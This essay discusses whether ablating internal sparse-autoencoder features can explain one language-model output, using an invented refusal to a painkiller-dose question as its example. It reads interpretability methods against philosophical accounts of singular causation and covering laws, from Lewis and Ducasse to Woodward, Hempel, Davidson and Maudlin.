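# Explaining a single model output by ablating internal features: whether it needs general laws, and what it can establish

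## One output, its internal features, and what ablation does to it

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Ablation is a standard experiment in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside such networks. Researchers overwrite an internal value with a different one, run the network again on the same input, and compare the two outputs. They often do this over many prompts to learn what a component generally does, but the same experiment can also be used to explain one response that a deployed model gave to one person.

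Suppose a user asks a chat model how many tablets of a painkiller are safe to take in a day, and the model refuses to answer. An engineer examines the model's internal activity on that prompt, finds a component that becomes active on questions about drug doses, switches it off and reruns the prompt. This time the model answers. The engineer reports that the model refused because that component was active. This may well explain the refusal. The question is whether the single comparison is enough to explain it, or whether the explanation also relies on a general law the engineer never tested, such as that components of this sort produce refusals in this model or in models like it.

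AI companies already look for explanations of this kind. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method OpenAI uses to estimate which internal components "actually caused a given completion", rather than which could have caused it had they been active. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes, Der, Kamath and Thompson report that investigators there typically start from a transcript in which a model did something worrying, then look for the important components active in it.

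### From a prompt to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A forward pass is one run of the network, from its input to its scores for the next token. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps for the transformer, the standard design. The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and a stack of layers then adds to these vectors. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block transforms the result at each position separately. Every block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The total at any depth is therefore a sum of contributions from the blocks before it, which makes the computation easier to take apart.

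At the end, the network turns the last vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. When only two options matter, the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the first option's logit minus the second's.

Each forward pass yields one token, which the software picks according to the network's probabilities. To write a whole reply, the software appends each token to the text and runs the network again. The probability of the whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the reply's earlier tokens.

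Each generated token is thus first an output and then an input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that "explaining the output" can therefore mean several things. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help explain what made "noir" the likely next word, but the word in the prompt that accounts for "noir" is "black". Nguyen also had a model answer 120 factual questions and scored every earlier token for its influence on the next one. The model's own previous tokens received 29% of the total and the user's question 25%. These scores measure influence on the next token, so treating them as a measure of what in the prompt accounts for the answer could understate how much the question mattered.

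Once a refusal has begun with "I'm sorry, but", those words probably settle most of what follows, so an explanation of its last word would mostly cite the first few. The investigator therefore has to choose exactly what to explain. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain the probability of the entire completion and look for causes only in the model's activity over the tokens of the prompt. A simpler choice is to compare the logits at the point where a refusal and an answer would diverge.

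### Features

Individual neurons make poor units of explanation because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the hypotheses that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of internal activity, and that a network can hold more of these directions than the space has dimensions by keeping them nearly perpendicular. A feature is one such direction treated as a variable, and its value on a given token measures how strongly the activity points that way.

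To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites the internal activity of the finished model as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Write $a$ for the vector of activity at some layer. The autoencoder first computes a value $z_i$ for each feature, and then rebuilds the activity from those values:

$$z_i=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot a+b_i),\qquad \hat a=c+\sum_i z_i\,d_i .$$

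Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $w_i$, $b_i$, $c$ and $d_i$ are learned during training. Training penalises both the distance between $a$ and its reconstruction $\hat a$ and the total feature activity. The second penalty pushes most $z_i$ to exactly zero on any one token, which makes the description short enough to read.

Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders of this kind on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then in production at Anthropic. Their largest set had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text and pictures, and others responded to brain science or to errors in code. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so the features may miss a fair amount of what the network computes. To support a feature's label,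 Templeton and colleagues checked whether the concept was reliably present in the text when the feature was active, and whether changing the feature's value changed the model's output in a way that matched the label.

Der, Kamath and Thompson note that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them related to syntax or to the particular words the model used. An engineer trying to explain a single refusal therefore has a great many candidate causes to consider, most of them uninteresting.

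### Ablation as a but-for test

To ablate a feature is to overwrite its value during a forward pass, so that the actual value no longer affects the output. Zhang and colleagues write the effect as a difference. For some number $F$ that describes the output, such as a logit, and an internal object $o$ forced to a new value $\tilde o$ (usually zero or an average),

$$\Delta F=F(\mathrm{do}(o\leftarrow\tilde o))-F(o).$$

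*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the operation. It treats the network as a deterministic causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of others. A "hard intervention" replaces one variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In a forward pass, everything computed before the edited point stays the same, and the network computes everything after it using the new value and the original weights.

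The comparison is a version of the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Write $f(x)$ for the output of network $f$ on input $x$, and $f_{S\leftarrow s'}(x)$ for the output when feature $S$ takes the replacement value $s'$. Then $S$ made a difference to this output if

$$f(x)\neq f_{S\leftarrow s'}(x).$$

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use this inequality, with zero as the replacement value, to express the claim that a component was necessary for what the model did on one specific input. (The choice of replacement value can change the verdict.)

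The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis took a cause to be "something that makes a difference", and said that an actual event $e$ causally depends on a distinct actual event $c$ if $e$ would not have occurred without $c$. To judge what would have happened, one holds the past fixed until just before $c$, removes $c$ by a small "miracle", and lets events unfold under the actual laws. Ablation comes close to this procedure. The earlier layers are the fixed past, the overwritten value is the miracle, and the later layers run as usual. Lewis considered such dependence sufficient for causation but not necessary, since a backup cause might have produced the same effect without $c$.

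For most events, nobody can carry out the comparison. Historians cannot rerun 1914 without the assassination. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) stress in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a neural network is a deterministic function that researchers can inspect exactly and alter at any point, with perfectly reproducible experiments. This is true of the forward pass, but not of the random choice of each token from the probabilities. For outcomes that involve chance, Lewis had a second definition, on which $e$ depends on $c$ if the chance of $e$ would have been much lower without $c$.

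Each ablation requires a separate forward pass, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically work with about two million features, so they estimate the effects instead, a procedure known as attribution. For each feature, they multiply the difference between its value and its average by the rate at which the model's loss on the completion changes with that value. A feature scores high only if it was active on the prompt and the completion was sensitive to it. The score approximates the effect of ablating the feature, but the approximation can be poor.

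### A worked example

The following model is invented, and far simpler than any real one. Only two features bear on whether it refuses. $F_1$ measures how strongly the prompt reads as a request about a drug dose, and $F_2$ how strongly the user seems to be young. The refusal margin, which is the logit for refusing minus the logit for answering, is

$$m=1.5\,F_1+0.5\,F_2-2,$$

and the probability of a refusal is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. On the painkiller question $F_1=2$ and $F_2=1$. The engineer ablates each feature in turn by setting it to zero.

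| Run | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | Margin $m$ | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| $F_1$ set to zero | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| $F_2$ set to zero | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

Without the drug-dose feature ($F_1$), the model would probably have answered, whereas without the youth feature ($F_2$), refusal would be slightly less probable but still the likelier response. If "the output" means the likelier of the two responses, the engineer can therefore say that $F_1$ made the difference and $F_2$ did not. If it means the margin itself, both features pass the but-for test, since ablating $F_2$ also changes the margin, from 1.5 to 1.0, and so would any active feature with a non-zero weight. Lewis's definition for chancy events gives a clear yes for $F_1$ and something closer to a no for $F_2$, though "much less" sets no threshold, and someone who cared about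 a drop of nine percentage points could dispute the second answer. The ablation supplies the numbers in the table but does not determine which of these outputs the user was asking about.

Attribution would have ranked the two features correctly here but underestimated the effect of removing $F_1$. At $m=1.5$, the probability falls by about 0.15 for each unit of margin lost. Removing $F_1$ takes away three units, so the estimated drop is 0.45, but the true drop is 0.64. The estimate is too low because the curve that converts margins to probabilities is flatter at 1.5 than around zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn of this weakness when the estimate starts from a flat part of such a curve.

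### This refusal and refusals in general

Philosophers distinguish singular causal claims, of the form "event $c$ caused event $e$", from general ones, of the form "$C$ causes $E$". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "smoking causes cancer" as an example of a general claim. A singular causal explanation explains one event by naming another that caused it. The engineer found that the high value of $F_1$ on this prompt caused this refusal, which is a singular claim. It is easy to mistake this for the general claim "$F_1$ causes refusals".

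Even in the invented model, a feature can determine the likelier response on one prompt but not on another. When $F_1=1$ and $F_2=0$, the drug-dose feature is active, yet the margin is −0.5 and the probability of refusal is 0.38, so the model will more likely answer. When $F_1=1$ and $F_2=2$, the margin is 0.5 and the model will more likely refuse. Setting $F_2$ to zero on that second prompt lowers the margin to −0.5, so ablating the youth feature changes the likelier response. It did not do so on the painkiller question, although the feature's weight in the formula is the same.

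Joshi and colleagues use their own example of refusal to show what each kind of evidence supports. If researchers edit a model's internal activity over a set of prompts and the refusal rate changes, they can claim that the edit changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. If they take one prompt on which the model wrongly complied and find an edit that would have made it refuse, they can claim this for that forward pass. To extend the claim to other inputs, they need a model of how the variables depend on one another. In a review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They judged the strength of claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which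 they acknowledge may be used only out of habit, so the figure reflects how people in the field write more than whether their findings are wrong.

General claims also differ in scope. In the invented model, each unit of $F_1$ adds 1.5 to the margin on every prompt, which is a regularity of one feature across inputs. The complete formula for $m$ is a regularity of one trained network. Both could be true of this set of weights and of nothing else. A claim about a model class, meaning all models that share an architecture or a training method, would be far broader. One example is the claim that every chat model trained to decline risky medical questions develops a drug-dose feature that raises its refusal margin. When philosophers ask whether explanation needs general laws, they mean true generalisations that cover all cases of a kind and support claims about cases that did not occur. Whether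 a regularity confined to one network counts as a law is part of the dispute.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that there is little theory of when findings carry over from one model to another, and separates research that describes a single case from research that seeks general claims. Trott also ran a test under about the most favourable conditions available. It examined a very simple component, attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in small models of four sizes from one family, with nine versions of each size that differed only in their random starting point. The heads appeared at nearly the same stage of training in all the models, after roughly two billion tokens, but their position in the network varied considerably more. The test shows that regularities across models exist, at least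 for a component this basic in models this closely related, but it is far from showing the same for a refusal feature in a commercial chat model.

The field's own definitions differ on whether mechanistic explanations involve laws. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe a causal mechanism as a function governed by "lawlike regularities", which makes something like a law part of every mechanistic explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in their companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), ask for a step-by-step causal chain "rather than statistical correlations or general laws".

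Philosophers of explanation have defended three views that bear on the engineer's report. Some hold that a single comparison can explain the refusal without any law. Others hold that every causal explanation relies on a law, whether or not anyone states it, so the report is incomplete until someone can identify one. A third group requires only a regularity of limited range, such as a relationship that still holds in this one network when the prompt or the feature's value changes within certain bounds. The three groups disagree on five questions: whether an investigator can replay a sampled response and compare it with what the model would otherwise have produced; what value should replace the ablated feature's; what to conclude when removing a cause leaves the output unchanged because another cause takes over; whether the features and their labels belong to the model or to the tool that found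 them; and whether an explanation of one response must also predict others.

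## The view that a single comparison explains without laws

Most philosophers since David Hume have taken causal laws to be more basic than causal relations between particular events. On their view, a short circuit causes a fire only because some law connects short circuits to fires. In their anthology *Causation*, Sosa and Tooley (1993) call the opposing view "singularist". It holds that one event can cause another even if no causal law covers them. If singularists are right, the drug-dose feature may have caused the refusal even if no law links such features to refusals.

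That is a claim about causation, whereas the engineer was offering an explanation. Someone could think that every cause falls under a law and still think that a good explanation need not mention the law. A network's weights fix the logits for every possible input, so they amount to a rule without exceptions, and a forward pass can't be an example of causation without a covering generalisation. The singularists have more to offer on the separate question of whether the engineer has to know or state any part of that rule.

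### Causation within one case

C. J. Ducasse, an American philosopher, defended a radical version of the view in a 1926 paper that Sosa and Tooley reprint. He defined the cause of a particular change as the only change in its immediate surroundings immediately before it. When a brick hits a window and the window breaks, an onlooker judges that the impact caused the breaking, believing that nothing else changed there just then. This judgment doesn't depend on what other bricks do to other windows. Ducasse accepted that there are causal laws, but he thought they generalise over facts that are each causal already.

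Ablation seems to fit this definition, since the engineer makes one change and holds the rest fixed. But the definition has an awkward consequence, which Ducasse noticed and accepted. Suppose a canary is singing nearby, so that sound waves reach the pane at the same instant as the brick. The song is part of the total change just before the breaking, so the definition includes it in the cause. Ducasse argued that the whole of that change caused this breaking in all its detail. People who say the song had nothing to do with it, he said, are answering a different question, namely which parts of the change could have been left out and the window still have broken. He called that question "wholly meaningless with regard to one single concrete event". Answering it requires a second case, like the first but without the song.

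The engineer's question is like the one about the canary. Under Ducasse's strict definition, the cause of the output is all the features active on the prompt, taken together. To single out one feature, the engineer needs a second case, which the ablated run provides. Ducasse would have counted the result as a small generalisation, because it concerns what two cases have in common, but it covers only two runs of one network on one prompt and so is far from being a law.

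In "Causality and Determination" (1971), Elizabeth Anscombe challenged the assumption, which she found in both Hume and his critics, that if an effect occurs in one case and not in an apparently similar one, there must be a further relevant difference between them. Anscombe saw no general reason to believe this. Someone who falls ill after a single contact with a carrier of a contagious disease can say where the illness came from, although a doctor could have said beforehand only that illness might follow. For Anscombe, "causality consists in the derivativeness of an effect from its causes". If the illness came from the contact, it doesn't follow that every such contact brings illness, which would be an additional fact, if true.

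The invented model of refusal behaves like the disease, because on some prompts the drug-dose feature is active and the model is still more likely to answer than refuse. Those prompts don't refute the engineer's claim about the painkiller question. A critic could correctly object that the prompts differ in a relevant way, as they always will in a deterministic computation. A forward pass therefore doesn't illustrate Anscombe's boldest idea, that a cause can fail to produce its effect even when nothing prevents it. The random choice of a token comes closer. It resembles an example she borrowed from the physicist Richard Feynman, in which a bomb is wired to a Geiger counter near radioactive material. Nothing determines whether the bomb will go off, but if it does, nobody will doubt what caused the explosion. Anscombe's more modest point does apply to the forward pass, since the engineer can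 know that this refusal came from the feature without knowing the formula that covers all the other prompts.

In another respect, Anscombe's account fits this view less well. The physicist Max Born had explained causation as the dependence of the effect on the cause, and she objected that, without this cause, the same effect might have come from another one. So on her view, a successful ablation is evidence that the refusal came from the feature, but "came from" doesn't mean that the refusal depended on the feature. She has some support from later debate, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has cast doubt on any simple analysis of singular causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause.

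In a 1966 essay, which Sosa and Tooley excerpt, Michael Scriven argued that attempts to define "cause" through necessary and sufficient conditions end up relying on the notion of cause itself. He pointed instead to historians and coroners, who know what can bring about a revolution or a death and what intermediate steps each cause involves, and who rule out candidates by looking for those steps. Scriven called this "a knowledge very unlike explicit knowledge of scientific laws". That seems right, but the coroner's knowledge is still general, since it comes largely from other deaths. Scriven's basic experimental case also requires more than one comparison, because $C$ is the cause of $E$ only if $E$ occurs "whenever and however we produce C" and never otherwise. The engineer has removed the feature once, on one prompt, and has not tried producing it anywhere. Scriven's account therefore supports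 explaining without laws better than it supports explaining from a single comparison.

### Woodward on what would have happened instead

James Woodward's papers of 1984 and 1986 come closest to what the engineer needs, because their subject is explanation itself. Carl Hempel had held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws, so that a singular explanation is at best an incomplete derivation. Woodward (1986), in *Are Singular Causal Explanations Implicit Covering-Law Explanations?*, denies this for explanations of the form "the occurrence of event $a$ caused the occurrence of event $b$". In one of his examples, "The short circuit caused the fire" explains the fire because anyone who accepts it learns, roughly, that there would have been no fire without the short circuit. Woodward sets aside cases in which something else would have started the fire anyway. He thinks that all explanations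 of why something happened, including those in quantum mechanics and general relativity, specify conditions under which an alternative would have occurred. Laws make this information easier to supply, but he holds that one can supply it without them.

In the invented model, an engineer who knew the complete formula could calculate that, with $F_2$ at 1, the model becomes more likely to answer the painkiller question than to refuse it when $F_1$ drops below 1. An engineer who had only run the ablation would know that the model tends to refuse when $F_1$ is 2 and to answer when it is zero. The formula gives a better explanation because it covers many more alternatives. But the second engineer can still say what the model would have done without the feature, and for Woodward that is enough to explain the refusal.

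Woodward also separates what makes a causal claim true from what entitles someone to assert it. Donald Davidson held that for every true singular causal claim, there is a law that covers the events involved. Even if he was right, it wouldn't follow that the engineer must know that law before making the claim.

A further argument is that singular explanations and derivations from laws explain different things. From the law that all $F$s are $G$s, and the fact that $a$ is an $F$, one can derive that $a$ is a $G$. The derivation explains why $a$ is a $G$, but takes for granted that $a$ exists. "The short circuit caused the fire" explains why the fire occurred at all. Woodward contrasts it with the claim that potassium salts caused the fire to be purple and odd-shaped. If the fire was purple and odd-shaped, the short circuit explains why that purple, odd-shaped fire occurred, because it is the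 same fire, but it doesn't explain the colour or the shape.

A defender of Hempel might try to close the gap with laws that specify when exactly one event of a given kind will occur. Woodward replies that astronomers, for example, have no special law for when exactly one eclipse will occur in some period. They apply the same laws of motion that would explain two or three eclipses, and show that the particular initial conditions of the bodies produce exactly one.

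This argument fits networks less well than the argument about alternatives. A fire may not occur at all, but a chat model asked about painkillers will produce some response whether or not the engineer ablates anything. One could therefore say that the ablation explains why the response had the property of being a refusal. In the 1986 paper, Woodward leaves open whether explanations of properties might fit Hempel's account after all, though he doubts it. One could also say that the refusal was an event, and that under ablation a different event, an answer, would have occurred instead. We can't use the two runs to choose between these descriptions, because the runs are the same under both. A singularist would do better to rely on the argument about alternatives, which holds under either description.

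The distinction is still useful as a warning about scope. If the refusal also included advice to ask a pharmacist, the drug-dose feature might explain the refusal but not the advice. To find out, the engineer would also have to check whether the advice appears in each run.

### Facts that laws do not settle

Woodward (1990), in *Supervenience and Singular Causal Statements*, argues that the laws, together with all the non-causal facts about particular events, do not always determine which event caused which. His argument uses causes that act independently and only with some probability. Suppose that one drug has a probability of 0.6 of producing recovery and another a probability of 0.2. A patient who takes both will recover with probability

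$$0.6+0.2-(0.6\times 0.2)=0.68.$$

The patient recovers. The first drug alone, the second alone, or both may have produced the recovery. The first drug alone is the most likely cause, accounting for 0.48 of the 0.68 probability of recovery, but the laws and the record of what happened are the same in every case. So if there is a fact about which drug worked, the laws and the record don't determine it.

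Woodward admits that this doesn't prove that any cause lacks a law, but he thinks it makes the demand for one look unmotivated. One of the main reasons people believed that every causal claim needs a law was that they hoped to analyse such claims into laws and non-causal facts, and the example shows that this analysis fails. Investigators also don't need to assume a law when they test such claims. They show that something was a possible cause and then rule out its rivals, much as Scriven's coroner does.

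The 1990 paper helps the engineer less than it first appears to. A forward pass involves no chance, so the complete formula and the feature values determine what every ablation would do, and nothing like the undecided question about the drugs arises. Woodward's notion of a possible cause also brings back some generality, because such a cause must have a stable tendency to produce its effect across a range of circumstances, even though it needn't fall under a law. Woodward's later *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* made this kind of stability the test of whether a generalisation can explain. Someone who argues by elimination has to know about these tendencies already, but an engineer who can switch off the suspected cause and observe the result may not need to.

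### Observing the missing case

The statistician Paul Holland gave the general difficulty its usual name in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Let $Y_t(u)$ be the outcome for a unit $u$, such as a patient, under treatment, and $Y_c(u)$ the outcome for the same unit without it. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

$$Y_t(u)-Y_c(u).$$

Nobody can observe a patient's outcome both with and without treatment, because the patient either received the treatment or did not. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Investigators can compare groups of patients instead, but this yields an average effect, which may differ from the effect on any particular patient. Or they can assume that two patients are alike in the relevant respects, or that one patient responds in the same way at different times and is unaffected by earlier trials. In each case they rely on something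 beyond the single event.

This is why singular explanations of fires and deaths may be suspected of relying on unstated general knowledge. Nobody observed what would have happened to the house without the short circuit. People's confidence that it would not have burned comes from what they know about houses and what sets them on fire.

With a network, the unit is the model on this prompt, at the point where it is about to refuse or answer. The two outcomes are $f(x)$ and $f_{S\leftarrow s'}(x)$. The engineer can compute both, so there is no need to infer from other prompts or other models what this one would have done with the feature at zero. Aaron Mueller, an interpretability researcher, noted in 2024 that such counterfactuals are easy to obtain from neural networks. The result would be the same even if the feature had the opposite effect on every other prompt.

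The ablated run is a new event, though. Suppose the user received the refusal on Monday and the engineer ran the ablation on Tuesday. Tuesday's result stands in for what would have happened on Monday, which relies on Holland's assumption that the unit hasn't changed. Few units satisfy this assumption as well as a network does, because the engineer can load the same weights, repeat the run without any edit and check that the logits match the original ones. So the single comparison does depend on one regularity, that this network gives the same logits whenever it receives the same input. But that regularity concerns only the reliability of a computation, not drug doses, refusals or other models. It doesn't connect the cause with the effect, as a philosopher who thinks that explanations need laws would presumably want a law to do.

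### What one prompt cannot settle

Suppose now that the engineer has never seen the formula for the refusal margin and has only the three runs on the painkiller question. Those runs fit the original formula, $m=1.5F_1+0.5F_2-2$, but they fit this one equally well:

$$m=2.5\,F_1+2.5\,F_2-F_1F_2-4.$$

In a network that follows the second formula, the two features interact, so the effect of the drug-dose feature depends on how young the user seems. The table compares the two networks' margins on the painkiller question and on the same question from a user who seems much younger.

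| Run | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | Margin, original formula | Margin, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller question | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $F_1$ set to zero | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| $F_2$ set to zero | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Much younger user | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $F_1$ set to zero | 0 | 3 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

On the painkiller question, the drug-dose feature makes the difference between refusing and answering in both networks, and the engineer's report is true of both. For the younger user, both networks refuse with a probability of 0.92, but ablating the feature would make the first more likely to answer and raise the second's probability of refusing to 0.97. The engineer could not have learned this from any of the runs on the original question.

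A singularist can fairly reply that why the feature had its effect is a separate question, just as a householder can learn what started a fire without learning any electrical theory. The engineer, however, probably wants to know more than what happened on Monday, since people usually investigate a refusal to decide what to change. Ducasse himself conceded that people care about single causes mainly for practical purposes, and that knowledge of them has direct practical value only once someone has generalised it. He said that applying a causal description to a new case requires assuming that the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differed from one another. An engineer who has studied only one prompt has no such differences to go by, so by this standard the finding extends only to an identical prompt.

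The wording of the report also introduces generality. Ducasse observed that naming a cause already generalises, because a name groups the event with others like it. The engineer calls $F_1$ the drug-dose feature, a label based on many texts besides this prompt. The engineer could instead report only that setting a certain numbered feature to zero moved the margin from 1.5 to −1.5. That would still be a singular causal claim, and it would still meet Woodward's condition, since it specifies when the alternative would have occurred. But it would tell a user very little about why the model refused. The engineer's version is informative because it draws on a regularity in the feature across inputs, which the ablation did not establish.

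## The view that every causal explanation relies on a law

The engineer's report relies on an unstated regularity. Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation set the terms of the debate from 1948 onwards, thought that every causal explanation relies on a regularity and that the regularity has to be a law. Donald Davidson and later defenders of laws made weaker claims. A neural network is useful for comparing these claims because its weights give an exact rule for every forward pass.

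### Explanation as deduction

Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), treats an explanation as an argument from whose premises one could have expected the event. His first example comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who was washing up when he saw soap bubbles emerge from under some hot tumblers he had placed upside down on a plate. The bubbles grew, stopped and then shrank back. The tumblers had trapped cool air, which expanded as the glass warmed it and contracted as the glass cooled. In a full statement of this explanation, some premises describe particular conditions ($C_1,\ldots,C_k$), such as the heat of the tumblers and the soapy water around their rims. Others state general laws ($L_1,\ldots,L_r$), such as the law that a gas expands when heated at constant pressure. Together they entail a sentence $E$ that describes the event:

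$$C_1,\ldots,C_k,\;L_1,\ldots,L_r\;\Rightarrow\;E.$$

Hempel called this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "involving laws"). The premises must be true, and the conclusion must not follow without the laws. An accidental regularity can't serve as a law. If every member of a school board happens to be bald, that doesn't explain why one of them is bald, and it gives no reason to think someone else would be bald if he joined. The gas law, by contrast, supports the claim that some unheated oxygen would have expanded if heated.

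Everyday causal explanations rarely look like this. "The short circuit caused the fire" mentions no law, and plenty of short circuits cause no fire. Hempel's own example is a haystack that burns because someone dropped a lighted cigarette into it. He takes this to mean that the cigarette fell into the hay and that the circumstances, which nobody has fully specified, were of a kind in which a fire always follows. The short circuit can be treated the same way. Hempel compares such a claim to a note that there is "a treasure hidden somewhere". The claim is only a sketch of an explanation until people state the conditions and laws, which makes it more useful in the way that narrowing down the place makes the note more useful.

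Hempel argued that a causal claim implies a law because a particular event happens only once. "Same cause, same effect" can't mean that this cigarette will fall again, so it has to mean that, in suitable circumstances, events of one kind always follow events of another. He also thought that the implied law distinguishes a causal claim from a mere sequence of events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, this was his answer to Michael Scriven, who had argued that "the impact of my knee tipped over the inkwell" explains the spill without any law. The answer has less force when an investigator can run the case again. The engineer can instead ablate each candidate to separate the cause of the refusal from whatever merely preceded it.

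Hempel would still have let the engineer make the report. He distinguished what a causal claim implies from the evidence that supports it, and he accepted that people can have good evidence that a law exists without knowing what it is. For example, statistics on smoking and lung cancer support the claim that smoking always leads to cancer under some set of conditions, although nobody can list those conditions. Similarly, the two runs may be good evidence that the feature caused the refusal, but on his view they leave the explanation incomplete.

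### A law that nobody has to know

Davidson kept the connection between causes and laws but dropped the requirement that anyone state the law. In "Causal Relations" (1967), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he separates events from the words people use to describe them. John Stuart Mill thought that when a man dies after his foot slips on a ladder, the slip is only part of the cause, since the man's weight mattered too. Davidson replies that if the man weighed twelve stone, his fall was the fall of a twelve-stone man, whether or not anyone mentions his weight. An incomplete description of the fall can therefore still pick out the whole event.

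An event can therefore fall under a law even if the law doesn't use our usual description of the event. No strict law mentions catastrophes, but last week's catastrophe in the village may have been an avalanche, which a physicist could describe even more precisely. Davidson claims that whenever one event causes another, a law covers them under some pair of descriptions. Someone can say that one event caused another without knowing those descriptions or the law. Davidson hoped that this would reconcile Hume with Ducasse, since "$a$ caused $b$" implies that there is a law but not which law it is.

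The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* notes that Davidson at first assumed this principle without arguing for it. Even if the principle is true, it concerns causation and leaves much room for explanation without laws. Davidson says that one can explain a fire at 3.01 by saying that a short circuit at 3.00 caused it, and that "this explanation makes no use of laws". Adding the law would greatly improve the explanation, but he doesn't treat the explanation without it as a failure.

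The engineer's report is also a slightly different kind of claim from the ones Davidson mainly had in mind. The activity at one layer is a single event with many properties, including the values of $F_1$ and $F_2$, and the engineer claims that this event caused the refusal because $F_1$ was high. Davidson considers a similar sentence, that a bridge or building collapsed because a bolt gave way so suddenly, and not simply because it gave way. He takes such sentences to be rudimentary explanations, which relate statements rather than events. The philosopher Max Kistler argues that causation relates whole events, but that people who want to explain or manipulate it have to know which of the events' properties matter to the laws. On that view, the engineer does need some knowledge of a law, though perhaps only that the output depends on $F_1$, which an ablation can show fairly directly.

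### Laws and what would have happened

Another argument against singularists who rely on the but-for test is that the test itself depends on laws. Lewis's procedure is to remove the cause and work out what would then happen under the actual laws, so different laws could give a different answer. In an ablation, the original weights serve as the laws. If they were changed too, the comparison would no longer show what the feature did.

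Tim Maudlin, in *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor* (2004), goes further, arguing that laws, his "third factor", explain why claims about causes are usually connected to claims about what would have happened. His first case is a world with Newton's laws in which forces act only between particles less than an angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre) apart. Particle P is at rest and later moves, and in between only particle Q came that close. Anyone who knows the laws can infer that Q set P moving. This inference is just as good if the surrounding space may be full of devices ready to launch a replacement if Q strays from its path, even though nobody can then say whether P would have moved without Q.

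The second case is the reverse of the first. A world is made of squares, each either occupied or empty, and the next state of a square depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. There are $2^9=512$ possible patterns, and someone tossed a coin to decide the outcome of each. With the list of outcomes, one can work out what would follow any change. Suppose two of the patterns differ only in one neighbour, and both lead to an occupied centre. In the pattern where that neighbour is occupied, is it part of what causes the centre to be occupied next?

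One answer is no, because emptying the square would have made no difference. The other is yes, because the laws of this world link whole patterns to outcomes, and if the square had been empty, a different law would have applied and happened to give the same result. Maudlin favours the second answer if the 512 rules have no simpler summary. But his point is that the disagreement is about the laws, and that people can disagree in this way even when they agree on everything that would have happened.

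Networks are more like the squares than the particles. An engineer with enough time could run any ablation on a prompt and still not know whether the network has a simpler description in terms of features. The invented model has one, because the formula for $m$ has one term for each feature. If a real network had no such description, Maudlin's reasoning would suggest that the only proper cause of the output is all the activity at an earlier layer, which is close to Ducasse's verdict on the brick and the canary.

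Maudlin adds that people find causes most easily when they can assume a default and a list of things that disturb it. Coroners look for a cause of death because living bodies normally stay alive. The engineer's report has this form too, if one assumes that a chat model answers questions unless something makes it refuse. That default has to come from knowledge of how the model usually behaves, because the weights don't contain it. The closest thing to it in the architecture is the residual stream, but every block normally adds something to that.

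None of this shows that the engineer must know the laws before running the test. People reasoning about Maudlin's particles need laws because they can't replay the collision, but the engineer can rerun the prompt.

### The weights as a law

Hempel said that his model fits deterministic physical theories best. In the mechanics of the planets, the positions and momenta at one time, together with the laws, fix those at any other. Historians and economists have nothing comparable, but anyone with a copy of a language model does. Given the activity at one layer, the weights fix the activity at the next. Writing $x_0$ for the painkiller question, the complete deduction is:

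- Law: whenever this network receives an input $x$, it produces the logits $f(x)$.
- Condition: the network received $x_0$.
- Conclusion: it produced the logits $f(x_0)$.

For the invented model, one can use the formula for the refusal margin as the law and $F_1=2$ and $F_2=1$ as the conditions and deduce that $m=1.5$.

This case suits the law theorist very well. The generalisation also meets the conditions that Hempel was willing to set for laws. It supports claims about prompts that nobody has entered. It mentions a particular network, but Galileo's law of falling bodies mentions the earth, and Hempel still allows that law to be used in explanations. He also requires that a law not be equivalent to a finite list of statements about individual cases, but the generalisation would meet this condition even if the formula were replaced by an enormous table of prompts and logits, because each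 row would apply to every occasion on which the network received that prompt.

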